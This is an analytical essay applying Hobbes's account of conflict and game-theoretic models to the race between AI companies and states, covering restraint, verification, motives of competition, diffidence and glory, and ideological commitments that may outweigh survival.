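Prudent people would cooperate with one another, but they can't easily tell who is prudent. In the four-round example, they need to be only one-third sure that a neighbour will keep the peace. If trusting the wrong person cost them 20 in the first round instead of giving them 1, the required trust would rise to about 92 per cent. Fewer than one shortsighted neighbour in ten would then be enough to make everyone attack. (Zenzinger allows that pockets of prudent people who recognise one another might still cooperate, but doubts that the shortsighted could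 take part in choosing a sovereign.)

The main difficulty with this account is that Hobbes says no way of securing oneself is "so reasonable, as Anticipation". Eggers argues that war in *Leviathan* does not depend on irrationality. Even the equality of hope that starts the quarrel rests on a realistic judgement of one's chances. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, adds that Hobbes needed people rational enough to set up a sovereign and obey it. Piirimäe also notes that Hampton herself says Hobbes's account "fails us" and has to be "fixed".

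Hampton's partial answer is that anticipation is reasonable for prudent people because their neighbours are shortsighted. But Hobbes recommends anticipation before he mentions anyone's errors. A simpler reason repetition might not bring peace is that the grim strategy works only for players who survive the first betrayal. Someone whose neighbour kills or enslaves them cannot retaliate in round two, so a far-sighted person who fears a decisive attack has good reason to strike first. The same problem arises if one country's AI could leave its rivals unable to respond.

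### A race that one breakthrough could end

AI development has been a repeated game so far. Companies release new models every few months and adjust their plans in response to their rivals, and governments revise their policies too. But Abraham and colleagues argue that the standard repeated game leaves out the essential fact that AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and that the game ends when it does.

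In the repeated model, two countries choose in each round whether to hold back or race. With probability p, the round passes without AGI and each country receives an interim payoff from ordinary progress. Otherwise AGI arrives and the countries receive the one-shot model's payoffs, which were R = 6, T = 7.4 and P = 5 with a shared cost of 1. Suppose the interim payoffs are 1 each for joint restraint, 0.5 each for joint racing, 1.5 for a lone racer and less than 0.5 for its rival. If either country races, both race from the next round on.

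When p is 0.9, nine rounds pass on average before AGI arrives, so continued restraint is worth 6 + 9 = 15 and a joint race is worth 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. A country that breaks the peace has a 10 per cent chance of getting 7.4 at once and a 90 per cent chance of getting 1.5 followed by a joint race. Its expected payoff is 0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9 × (1.5 + 9.5) = 10.64.

| Chance that a round passes without AGI | Value of continued restraint | Value of racing now |
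|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 10.64 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 7.31 |
| 30% | 6.43 | 7.19 |

Restraint fails when p is below about 0.555, meaning AGI has more than about a 44.5 per cent chance of arriving in each round. When p is higher, the threat of retaliation sustains restraint. If each country had to choose one policy and keep to it until AGI arrived, racing would be the better choice at every value of p.

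In practice, a round is the time a country takes to discover that its rival is racing and respond. Suppose AGI has an even chance of arriving in any given year. If this takes a year, racing is worth 7.2 and restraint 7, so the countries race. If it takes six months, p rises to about 0.71 and each round brings only half as much interim income. Restraint is then worth 7.2 and racing 6.7. Quicker detection can therefore save an agreement even if AGI is expected just as soon.

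Interim payoffs matter just as much, because retaliation deters racing only if joint racing is less profitable than joint restraint in the years before AGI. This could be true of countries that would otherwise spend heavily on matching each other's projects. It is less obviously true of companies, whose customers pay for better models. If a joint race brought each company more income than joint restraint, the threat of a race would be a much weaker deterrent, and a long wait for AGI would make racing more attractive.

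An uncertain arrival date for AGI makes restraint easier to sustain, because neither country knows which round is the last. But a shared forecast could undermine restraint as much as a fixed deadline would. Suppose both countries expect AGI to become so likely in 2030 that they will race from then on, whatever has happened before. Restraint in 2029 can then earn no reward in 2030, so neither country has a reason to hold back in 2029, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present.

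### Two companies and a rising safety limit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published the same month, examines whether profit-seeking companies could slow down without government intervention.

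In their model, two companies can change speed at any moment, anywhere between zero and a top speed. Safety research and public institutions raise the safe level of capability at a constant rate, which is slower than a company's top speed. Disaster is impossible while the leading company stays at or below the safe level. Above it, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard rate, which measures how likely a disaster is at each moment, depends on how far the leader is above the safe level. The cooperative outcome is "pacing", in which both companies advance exactly as fast as the safe level rises.

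Suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both companies pace and by 20 per cent if both race. If only one races, its profits grow by 30 per cent a year and its rival's don't grow. Both companies discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and the hazard rate is the same however far above the safe level they go. The table gives each payoff in years of current profit.

| Hazard rate per year | R | T | P | S | Game if neither can change course | What is stable if both can |
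|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 2.9 | Deadlock | Only racing |
| 15% | 5 | 6.7 | 4 | 2.2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 5 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.8 | Assurance game | Only pacing |

Below a hazard rate of 10 per cent, the companies would rather race together than pace together, so a threat to race deters neither. This cutoff equals the extra growth both get from racing together. The upper cutoff of 20 per cent equals the extra growth a company gets by racing alone. Between 10 and 20 per cent, a company would race if its rival never responded, but the prospect of a joint race can keep both pacing. If both are already racing, though, neither gains by slowing down alone.

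Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company that is slightly ahead does better by waiting at the safe level while its rival catches up, even if the rival will never slow down. But if both companies are already far enough beyond the safe level, they keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because safety research would take too long to catch up. The strategy therefore helps least when companies try to slow down late.

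Patience makes pacing easier only if the danger grows as the race goes on. The two cutoffs in the table assume a constant hazard, so they would be the same at any discount rate the model allows. If the hazard rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety, the worst of the danger comes late, and patient companies give it more weight. This case is the closest the model comes to Hampton's view of war. Faster progress on safety also favours pacing, because racing then brings less extra growth.

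The analysis so far assumes that each company can see how capable its rival's systems are, but a company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before capabilities become visible and start to affect profits and risk. During the delay, a company can race undetected and build a lead that it will keep even if its rival then races too. In the example, with a hazard rate of 15 per cent, pacing survives unless companies can hide their progress for more than about three years. At 11 per cent, the limit is about six months.

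Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in the companies to report on internal progress. These evaluators would need to tell rivals promptly, since a report that reached only the public authorities, or arrived a year late, would not shorten the delay before rivals learn of that progress. Companies are likely to resist sharing such valuable information.

### Three mistakes that can start a race

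Someone who blames an AI race on shortsightedness may mean that the players discount the future, misjudge the risk or misjudge a rival's progress. In the repeated RAND model, any of the three can lead players to race when they would otherwise have shown restraint, but they call for different remedies.

Discounting the future weakens the threat of retaliation. At p = 0.9, restraint is better by more than 4 if a payoff in the next round counts as much as one now, but racing is better if it counts for less than about 58 per cent as much. Heavy discounting is the attitude of Zenzinger's people who understand that the game is repeated but don't care. It may also be rational for the individuals who decide. A minister who expects to lose office next year, or a chief executive whose company is running out of money, has little reason to value what comes later. Better forecasts would not change their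 minds, though longer-term funding might help the company.

Misjudging the risk is a different problem, because a patient player can do it too. Suppose p is 0.6 and racing actually causes each country a loss of 1 when AGI arrives. Restraint is then worth 7.5 and racing 7.31. A country that estimates the loss at 0.5 values racing at 7.81, so it races. It needs better evidence about the technology, since caring more about the future would not correct its mistake.

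A country can also judge the risk correctly but greatly overestimate how close its rival is to AGI. If p is really 0.9 but a country believes it is 0.3, it will race for an expected payoff of 7.19, giving up a peace that is actually worth 15 for a race that is actually worth 10.64. Inspection could correct this mistake. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was still far from AGI, the leader could stop worrying about being overtaken and spend the time on safety.

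The same monitoring could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a country that learned its rival was about to finish might deploy an unsafe system of its own first. Tan calls this "breakout" and expects good monitoring to produce a stable period of development followed by a sprint.

### Far-sighted players who deploy too early

In Tan's 2025 model, a disastrous race can happen without shortsightedness or miscalculation. The players know the risk, know that their rival is ready, and may be arbitrarily patient. They still deploy too early because the alternative for each is to let the other deploy first.

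In the earlier example (a cost of 10, an 80 per cent chance of safety, and a loss of 200 for each country in a disaster), deploying first is better than coming second if AGI is worth more than 12.5 to the winner. But deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 62.5. The "suicide region" lies between these figures. If a disaster would cost 400, the upper figure rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

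Tan also assumes that safety research continues until deployment, with diminishing returns. Doubling the time spent on it would raise the chance of success from 80 to 96 per cent. If AGI is worth 50, the country that deployed first after this longer period would gain 30 on average, whereas deploying now loses 10. The players understand this, but neither expects the other to wait.

This is closer to Hobbes's own account than Hampton's is, since the players strike early for good reasons and not because they forget the future. But this doesn't make racing their only rational choice. If both countries waited until the chance of success was 96 per cent, and each was equally likely to deploy first, each could expect a payoff of 11. If both tried to deploy now, each could expect −25. If only one deployed now, it would get −10 and its rival −40. With only these two dates to choose from, the countries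 are in an assurance game with a required trust of about 42 per cent.

However, the countries can deploy on any date. By deploying a day before the agreed date, a country could secure almost the full gain of 30. Its rival, expecting this, would plan to deploy a day before that, and so on back towards the present. The agreed date works like a known last round in a repeated game. Tan proposes sharing the prize. If the country that came second received half of it, deploying first would bring no advantage to offset the loss of 10, so neither country would have a reason to deploy early.

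## Competition, diffidence and glory as different games

Tan's proposal to share the prize works only if two countries can share it. Hobbes thought people also fight over things that only one of them can have, and sometimes over a mere insult. He named three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; diffidence, for safety; and glory, for reputation. All three can lead to the same move, but their payoffs and remedies differ.

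### Competition for what only one can have

Eggers objects to treating the state of nature as one large game that everyone plays all the time. Sometimes people can take what they need without meeting a rival. At other times, two people want the same thing but could live without it, or both need it to survive and there is only enough for one.

If two people want the same thing but could live without it, what happens depends on their temperaments. Eggers uses Kavka's terms, calling Hobbes's modest people "moderates" and his conquerors "dominators". Two dominators would each rather fight than let the other have the thing, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two moderates would each rather give it up than fight, so they are in a game of chicken. If a dominator meets a moderate, the dominator takes it.

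Temperament stops mattering when survival is at stake. Suppose two people find enough food to get only one of them through the winter, and each person's payoff is their chance of survival.

| A winter's food for one | B gives way | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A fights** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If both give way, both starve. Eggers removes the option of giving way, because Hobbes's people cannot choose certain death. That leaves a fight in which one lives and the other dies. It is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss, and it has no cooperative outcome that trust or punishment could bring about.

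A real fight might not be zero-sum, because it could kill both people or spoil the food. If there were a one-in-five chance of that, each would survive a fight with probability 0.4, while a coin toss for the food would raise that to 0.5. But the loser of the toss would have to starve without resisting. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that nobody can be bound to do this, since people will always risk death by resisting rather than accept certain death. Drawing lots can therefore settle only disputes that the loser can survive.

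Eggers argues that occasional shortages are enough to teach people that even a moderate may attack them. People then gather as much power and as many goods as they can, so that they never depend on something they don't have. Fear of robbery also discourages them from planting crops, which makes shortages more common. A sovereign can reverse this process by protecting those who plant, even though it could not have helped the two people with one winter's food.

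### Which AI prizes are indivisible

A lasting strategic lead is indivisible, since two countries cannot each dominate the other. But unlike the two people with the food, both countries survive if neither gains that lead.

Suppose a country cares only about its independence. It scores 1 if it stays independent and 0 if it loses its independence to a rival or to an AI disaster, and any race carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. Mutual restraint is worth 1, racing alone 0.9, and holding back alone 0. If both race and each is equally likely to win, racing is worth 0.45. This is an assurance game with a required trust of about 82 per cent. The prize is indivisible, but the country's only reason to pursue it is distrust of its rival, which is the defensive motive that *The Manhattan Trap* attributes to supporters of racing.

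The race is zero-sum in Eggers's sense only if a country would be doomed without the lead even if nobody else had it. That is hard to believe of the United States or China, but easier to believe of a company with large debts, which might go bankrupt if the whole industry slowed down.

Most commercial gains can be divided. Developers can split customers and revenue in any proportion, and the total can grow. Market share is an exception, because one company's share can rise only if another's falls. The inputs are scarce but also divisible. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis describes a contest for chips, memory and energy, and expects the bottleneck to move from memory chips to something else. These shortages are closer to Eggers's temporary shortages than to his winter-or-death cases, since manufacturers can build more factories.

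Some vital benefits give nobody a reason to fight, because one person's use of them takes nothing from anyone else. One speaker on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, does not care whether a cure for cancer comes from China or the United States.

What the players want from AI therefore determines how much of the race is over an indivisible prize. The writer Sebastian Mallaby argued on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the winner may be the country that puts AI to work across its economy, rather than the one that builds the smartest model first. Both countries could put AI to work in this way. *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a podcast interview with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, contrasts an American focus on AGI with a Chinese focus on practical applications. If Chan is right, the two governments are partly pursuing different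 prizes, although either could still fear what the other might do with its AI.

### Diffidence and what it takes to remove it

Diffidence requires uncertainty about what the rival will do. If the independence-minded country is certain that its rival will hold back, it gets 1 by holding back and 0.9 by racing, so it holds back. If it is certain that its rival will race, it races too, but out of prudence rather than diffidence. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 0.7 on average and racing about 0.77, so it races. If the rival would have held back, the country has taken an unnecessary 10 per cent risk of disaster.

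Knowing what a rival wants does not always remove this doubt. Schaefer and Sohn point out that peaceful people may also worry that others don't know they are peaceful. I might attack you because I expect you to attack me, which you might do because you expect me to attack you. Piirimäe notes that this reasoning can go on forever. It ends only when each player knows what the other intends to do.

In chapter 14, Hobbes says that fear releases someone from an agreement only if its cause arises after the agreement is made, such as a new fact or a sign that the other side will not perform. A fear that did not stop you from promising cannot excuse you from keeping the promise. By this rule, a country that discovered a hidden data centre after signing a treaty could withdraw, but one that only had its old suspicions could not. But Hobbes also makes everyone in the state of nature the judge of their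 own fears, so no one could rule that the suspicious country's evidence was too weak.

### Glory as a payoff

Hobbes says that people expect others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and that they will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". In chapter 17 he argues that bees and ants live together peacefully without a sovereign partly because they do not compete for honour, whereas man's joy "consisteth in comparing himself with other men".

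Eggers leaves glory out of his explanation of war. He argues that resenting an insult is different from wanting to rule people, and that competition and diffidence would cause war without glory. Piirimäe gives glory a larger role, arguing that people who let others undervalue them invite attack, so nearly everyone has a defensive reason to care about their reputation. A few reckless people go further and risk their lives for the pleasure of conquest.

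Piirimäe uses a formula from Michael Taylor to show how glory can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. A player gives weight α to its lead over the other player and weight 1 − α to its own payoff, which simplifies to

utility = own payoff − α × rival's payoff

If each player subtracts α = 0.5 times the other's payoff from its own, the assurance game with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth 4 − 2 = 2, but racing alone is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Mutual racing is worth 1 and restraining alone −0.5. This happens whenever α is above (R − T)/(R − S), which is one-third here. Piirimäe thinks Hobbes would put T closer to R and S further below it. With payoffs of 4, 3.5, 2 and 0.5, the threshold falls to one-seventh.

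Piirimäe acknowledges that the numbers are conjectural. A more serious problem is that the formula treats defensive glory (hating to be behind) and reckless glory (enjoying being ahead) as the same thing, although Piirimäe attributes only the defensive kind to most people. Suppose a player with the original payoffs loses half a point for every point by which it trails, and does not care about leading. Only S changes, falling from 1 to 0. The game is still an assurance game, but the required trust rises from one-half to two-thirds. If the player instead enjoys being ahead, T rises. Once each point of lead is worth more than half a point, T exceeds R, and the player will race even against a rival it trusts completely.

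Schaefer and Sohn's utility function separates players who enjoy a lead from those who do not. It starts from material payoffs, which could be money, land or safety: 3 for racing alone, 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. These are in the order of a prisoner's dilemma, but players also care about the gap between them:

utility = own payoff − α × own lead − |α| × rival's lead

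A player that is behind has a lead of zero. The parameter α measures modesty. A player with a positive α dislikes a gap in either direction, while one with a negative α enjoys being ahead but dislikes being behind.

| α | R | T | P | S | Game if both players have this α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | On the border |
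| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | Assurance game |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 | Assurance game |

Racing alone gives a player a lead of 3, which a modest player values at 3 − 3α. This equals the 2 from mutual restraint when α is one-third, and restraint is better when α is higher. A player with an α of −1 values racing alone at 3 + 3 = 6. If the players can see each other's α, mutual restraint is an equilibrium as long as both values are at least one-third, but hiding α can destroy cooperation even when nearly everyone is modest.

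Doubt about the rival's move still matters. A player with an α of 1/2 needs to be about 83 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint, and one with an α of 1 needs to be two-thirds sure. The required confidence never falls below one-half, however modest the player, because a very modest player also hates being left behind.

A country with a large lead might frighten its rival into sabotage or war. A government that took this danger seriously would act much like a modest player, who dislikes being ahead, even though few officials would be troubled by a rival's weakness for its own sake. Strictly speaking, the danger would lower the government's material payoff from racing alone and leave α unchanged.

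### The same move from different motives

AI leaders have expressed all three motives. Hassabis described competition for gain when he told Semafor that AI had entered an era of "full commercialization", in which a company must balance serving its customers with training new models. At Davos in January 2026, he spoke more about standing. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said he had always been confident of getting back to "the top of the leaderboards", though the moderator had just invited an answer about rank by raising the "pecking order" of the race.

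Dario Amodei's remarks at Davos were mostly about safety. The podcast The AI Daily Brief quoted him as saying that Anthropic could not simply slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that he also compared those sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Without them, he argued, the competition would be between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the two could work something out. This suggests diffidence towards China and considerable trust in Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

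Each of these statements has another plausible reading. A place at the top of the leaderboards attracts customers and researchers, so a company that cared only about money would want it too. A ban on chip sales might protect the United States, but it would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. And a company that races only because it distrusts its rivals still needs revenue to pay for its computers. Even people inside the industry have to guess at each other's motives. Hassabis remarked on how early another company had made a commercial move and suggested that "maybe they feel they need to make more revenue now".

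The motives of states are no easier to identify. Hendrycks and colleagues say states compete to protect themselves rather than to dominate, but they also warn of "destabilizing bids for economic and military dominance". These statements are compatible because a state may think dominance is the only reliable protection. Hobbes recommended anticipation for the same reason. He also observed in chapter 17 that kingdoms expand "upon all pretences of danger", which suggests he did not believe every claim of self-defence.

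In Schaefer and Sohn's example, a player that loves being ahead always races, and so does one that cares only about its own material payoff. A very modest player races too if it is less than two-thirds sure of its rival. An outsider who saw all three racing could not tell which motive each one had.

### Dividing, verifying and caring less about being first

Players who race for gain may stop if they can divide the prize. Suppose that in Schaefer and Sohn's example a lone racer had to give its rival 1.2 of its 3 points. A player with an α of 0 would then get 1.8 from racing alone, less than the 2 from mutual restraint. A player with an α of −1 would still race, because its lead of 0.6 would raise the value of its 1.8 points to 2.4. An equal split would stop both types of player, since racing alone would no longer produce a lead.

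Hobbes reserved the drawing of lots for things that people could neither divide nor share. Countries could divide revenue or chips, and could share medical discoveries or run a research project together. But a promise to share a strategic lead would be worth little once one country had the lead.

Players driven by diffidence need verification. Hobbes says in chapter 15 that people who want peace will still disagree about whether someone did something, and must accept the judgement of an arbitrator who does not stand to gain from either side's victory. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, proposes that AI developers form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. This would fail Hobbes's test, since the developers would be judging their own cases. But companies that had to pay for each other's accidents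 would have a good reason to look for dangerous behaviour.

Verification does little to curb the pursuit of glory, and it could make matters worse if inspectors published how capable each side's systems were, because their report would serve as another leaderboard. The inspectors could avoid this by reporting only whether each side had kept to the agreement.

The remedy for glory is to make being first matter less. Hobbes's eighth law of nature forbids people to show contempt for each other, and his ninth requires them to acknowledge each other as equals. He argues that people who think themselves equal will make peace only "upon equal terms", even if they are not in fact equal. A treaty that permanently fixed the American lead would therefore be hard for China to accept, even if it made both countries safer. Glory could also be a reason for restraint, because some people take pride in keeping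 their word, but Hobbes thinks they are too rare to rely on.

How much this remedy achieves depends on the material payoffs. In Piirimäe's first example, the players return to an assurance game once α falls below one-third, because mutual restraint was always materially better. In Schaefer and Sohn's example, a player that stops enjoying its lead values racing alone at 3 instead of 6. That is still more than the 2 it gets from mutual restraint, so it continues to race for material gain, though no longer for glory.

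## Interests that outweigh survival

Someone who fights to the death over an insult puts honour above survival. The usual reading of Hobbes treats such people as exceptions and concludes that a sovereign can control nearly everyone by threatening death. Lloyd (1992) rejects this reading in *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan*. She argues that Hobbes blamed civil disorder largely on "transcendent interests", meaning interests people are willing to die for, and that he never thought force alone could keep the peace.

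*The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2010), a review of Lloyd's work, lists moral duty, duty to God and the hope of salvation as the typical transcendent interests. People other than martyrs have such interests too. In an interview with Marshall in *Decriminalising Hobbes*, Lloyd also mentions people who volunteer as soldiers and parents who protect their children.

### Believers whom threats cannot control

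Hobbes's main example was the English Civil War. In *Behemoth*, his history of the war, ambitious preachers persuade ordinary people that God requires them to resist the king. If people don't know their duty, Hobbes asks, what can force them to obey the law? "An army you will say. But what shall force the army?" A ruler's power to punish therefore depends on the beliefs of those who carry out the punishment. Hobbes traced the trouble to the universities, which he compared to the Trojan horse (quoted in Brown, *Hobbes and the Treason of the Intellectuals*).

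Hobbes makes the same point in general terms in chapter 38 of *Leviathan*, where he says that no state can survive if anyone but the sovereign can offer a reward greater than life or a punishment greater than death. A preacher who promises heaven and threatens hell can do both. According to *Hell and Anxiety in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2011), Hobbes held that people fear damnation more than violent death. He wrote that it would be "madnesse to obey" a command if obeying it meant eternal death.

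Hobbes answered by reinterpreting the Bible. He argued that the fires of hell are eternal, but that the damned die a second time instead of burning for ever. This reduces the punishment but not the reward, since the saved still live for ever. So he also tried to change what believers thought they had to do to be saved, arguing that Scripture requires them to obey whatever sovereign they have. He wanted the universities to teach *Leviathan* to the next generation.

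Lloyd's reviewer says this remedy avoids coercion, but in *Behemoth* Hobbes considers violence. He recounts that Ethiopian kings used to kill themselves when their priests ordered it, until King Ergamenes had the priests killed. He suggests that Charles I could have prevented much greater bloodshed by killing the seditious ministers before they preached. Hobbes doubted that threats could control a convinced believer, but he thought force could stop people from spreading the belief.

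### The case for fear of death

There is also good evidence for reading fear of death as Hobbes's foundation. Hobbes names it first among the passions that incline people to peace, and in chapter 17 he says that people found states to preserve themselves and that fear of punishment holds them to their agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* says he assumes that most people have a very strong desire to survive, which leaves room for a few martyrs, too few to endanger a state.

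Leo Strauss, who thought Hobbes based his politics on the fear of violent death, addressed the problem of hell in *Natural Right and History* (1953). He accepted that people who believe in invisible powers fear them more than they fear death. He concluded that Hobbes's politics could succeed only if enlightenment weakened that belief, so that death again became the greater fear. People who die to avoid hell are arguably still acting in their own interest, only over a longer period.

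That last argument works for salvation but not for duty or revenge, and Hobbes says in chapter 15 that most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. Lloyd accepts that people naturally fear death, but she thinks Hobbes used this fact mainly to show that nobody should be blamed for self-defence. Her reading explains the civil war better, and it explains why Hobbes gave about half of *Leviathan* to religion. But fear of death still explains more simply why people with no particular cause would want a sovereign.

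Gregory Kavka, who applied Hobbes to nuclear deterrence, used to tell Lloyd that her reading of Hobbes was probably the historically accurate one, but that his own game-theoretic reading was more relevant to current events. Lloyd replies that this was before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In any case, payoffs can reflect more than survival, so a modeller can represent a transcendent interest just by changing the numbers.

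### Transcendent interests in the AI race

One such interest is the defeat of a rival political system. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, calls losing the race to "Communist China" the real AI threat to humanity. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country that falls behind might never catch up, because better AI helps to build better AI. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Elgan also quotes Senator Chris Coons, who gives more ordinary reasons for winning that Hobbes's moderates would understand, such as preventing cyberattacks and protecting the economy. Bessent may have had these reasons in mind too, but taken literally, his words imply that even the risk of losing control of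 AI would not matter if China pulled ahead.

Other people think that creating minds superior to our own is good in itself, or even a duty. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than fear it. Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2005) imagines this belief causing a religious war between "Cosmists" who want to build godlike machines and "Terrans" who would kill to stop them.

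A third group believes that people will die if AI is delayed. The investor Marc Andreessen writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them had nobody held it back. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, sees more danger in accelerationism, the belief that technology should advance as fast as possible, than in China. People who worry about delay have a transcendent interest, one they put above their own survival, only if they would take risks with AI for other people's sake. An executive who takes those risks in the hope of living for centuries is still pursuing their own survival.

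These beliefs are easier to find in individuals than in companies or states. A founder may feel a duty to build superior minds while the company's investors mostly want a return, and a government's official ideology may matter more to some ministers than to others. How much these beliefs matter depends on how much the believers influence the decision.

### Dreading defeat and discounting disaster

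The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can show how such beliefs affect the game. The calculation that follows is not from that post, which does not discuss ideology. It starts from the same values as before, with winning worth W = 1, a disaster costing D = 20, and a 10 per cent chance (q) that the winner loses control. If defeat costs L, the payoffs for mutual racing and for restraining alone become

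- P = (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD
- S = −(1 − q)L − qD

| The player's view | R | T | P | S | Game if both share this view | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values (L = 1, D = 20) | 0 | −1.1 | −2 | −2.9 | Assurance game | 45% |
| Defeat is ten times as bad (L = 10) | 0 | −1.1 | −6.05 | −11 | Assurance game | 82% |
| Defeat is worse than disaster (L = 40) | 0 | −1.1 | −19.55 | −38 | Assurance game | 94% |
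| Disaster is less bad (D = 5) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |

As before, dreading defeat raises the trust a player needs to hold back but doesn't change the game, even in the third row, where the player would rather be dead than ruled by its rival. Hatred of the rival's system is therefore a reason to demand very good evidence that the rival will hold back, but not a reason to race if it certainly will.

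A player that minds disaster less is a harder case. With D at 5, racing alone is worth 0.4, so the player races even if it is certain its rival will hold back. Someone who thought an uncontrolled AI might be a worthy successor to humanity could easily mind disaster this little. If both players welcomed losing control and valued it at 1, mutual racing would be worth 0.1 and mutual restraint still 0, so both would prefer mutual racing and the game would be a deadlock.

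The belief that delay kills people also narrows the gap between disaster and restraint, but by making restraint worse. If we keep the other original values and lower R to −1, the game is still an assurance game, with a required trust of 90 per cent. At −1.5 it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and at −2.5 it becomes deadlock.

Zeal for a cause can also raise the value of winning. A reader of the post pointed out that the winner might get to use much of the universe's resources for its own values, which could make W as large as D. Even against a restrained rival, a player would then hold back only if the risk exceeded 50 per cent. The reader doubted that real decision-makers think this way, and most probably don't. But with D still at 20, a government that wanted to spread its system would be tempted to race alone if it valued winning at only a little over 2.2. The same ideology can therefore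 produce either game, depending on whether its followers mainly want to avoid conquest or to convert everyone else.

### Whether such players can be paid or punished

Side payments are a poor way to reassure a player that dreads defeat. With L at 10, a reward for mutual restraint would have to be worth 4.95, nearly five times as much as winning, to bring the required trust back down to 45 per cent. Inspection would do more. Suppose the player initially thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back, and inspectors always clear a restrained rival. A clean report would then justify restraint as long as inspectors missed no more than about 22 per cent of violations with L at 10, or about 6 per cent with L at 40.

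Payments and penalties look more useful against a player that discounts disaster, because its temptation to race is small. With D at 5, a reward of 1.5 for mutual restraint would produce an assurance game with a required trust of 45 per cent, and a guaranteed penalty of 1 for racing would make restraint dominant. But this assumes that the player will trade its cause for money, or for anything else on the same scale.

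People often refuse to trade something they hold sacred for material gain. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed Israeli settlers and Palestinians about compromises over land, Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. Among people who treated these issues as sacred, offers of money or other material benefits increased support for violence. Support fell when the other side made a symbolic concession by giving up something it held sacred. Nobody has shown that AI developers or officials would react the same way, but someone who regards delay as murder could well see payment for delay as a bribe.

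Punishment can work if it threatens what the person cares about. Lloyd retells Hobbes's story about a town where young women were hanging themselves. The threat of death could not deter them, but the suicides stopped when the elders decreed that the bodies would be stripped and displayed, because the women cared about their honour. Similarly, a founder who feels a duty to create superior minds might ignore a fine but respond to the threat of losing control of the project to people who would build it differently.

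Force can also stop people it cannot deter. A believer who will accept any penalty still needs chips, electricity, engineers and money, and most of the people who supply them have ordinary interests. A national government could therefore stop a zealous company by threatening its investors and suppliers. The United States and China have no government above them that could do this, and each can build much of what it needs at home. The preachers in *Behemoth* similarly depended on followers, which is one reason Hobbes thought silencing a few preachers would have been enough.

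### What persuasion would have to change

One approach is to convince people that the danger is greater than they think. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) argues for making both AI sceptics and China "properly scared". This would work on someone who already considers a disaster terrible but unlikely. Someone with a transcendent interest would take much more persuading. To bring the required trust to 45 per cent, the estimated risk would have to rise from 10 to about 28 per cent for the player with L at 10, and to about 31 per cent for the one with D at 5.

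Lloyd thinks Hobbes had a better method: begin with each person's own beliefs and show that peace serves them. Hobbes told Christians that obedience was necessary for salvation and told everyone else that it was the best way to stay safe. Both groups could obey for their own reasons without agreeing about God. An advantage of this method for rival states is that neither has to give up its ideology.

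People who want democracy to win might consider Katzke and Futerman's warning that a secret race could give a few people the means to carry out a coup. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) uses Dario Amodei's beliefs against his case for staying ahead of China. Bauschard asks why we should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. People who want to save lives might consider Nick Bostrom's argument, which takes the harm of delay very seriously and still finds that a short wait is often worthwhile.

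Someone who welcomes AI successors may care a great deal about which successors they get. Suppose such a person values a worthy successor at 0 and a worthless one at −20, and thinks an AI that escaped control would have a 75 per cent chance of being worthy. The expected loss is 5, which gives the prisoner's dilemma in the table. If evidence about hurried development lowered that chance to 25 per cent, the expected loss would rise to 15. The game would then become an assurance game with a required trust of 60 per cent, even if the person valued humanity no more than before.

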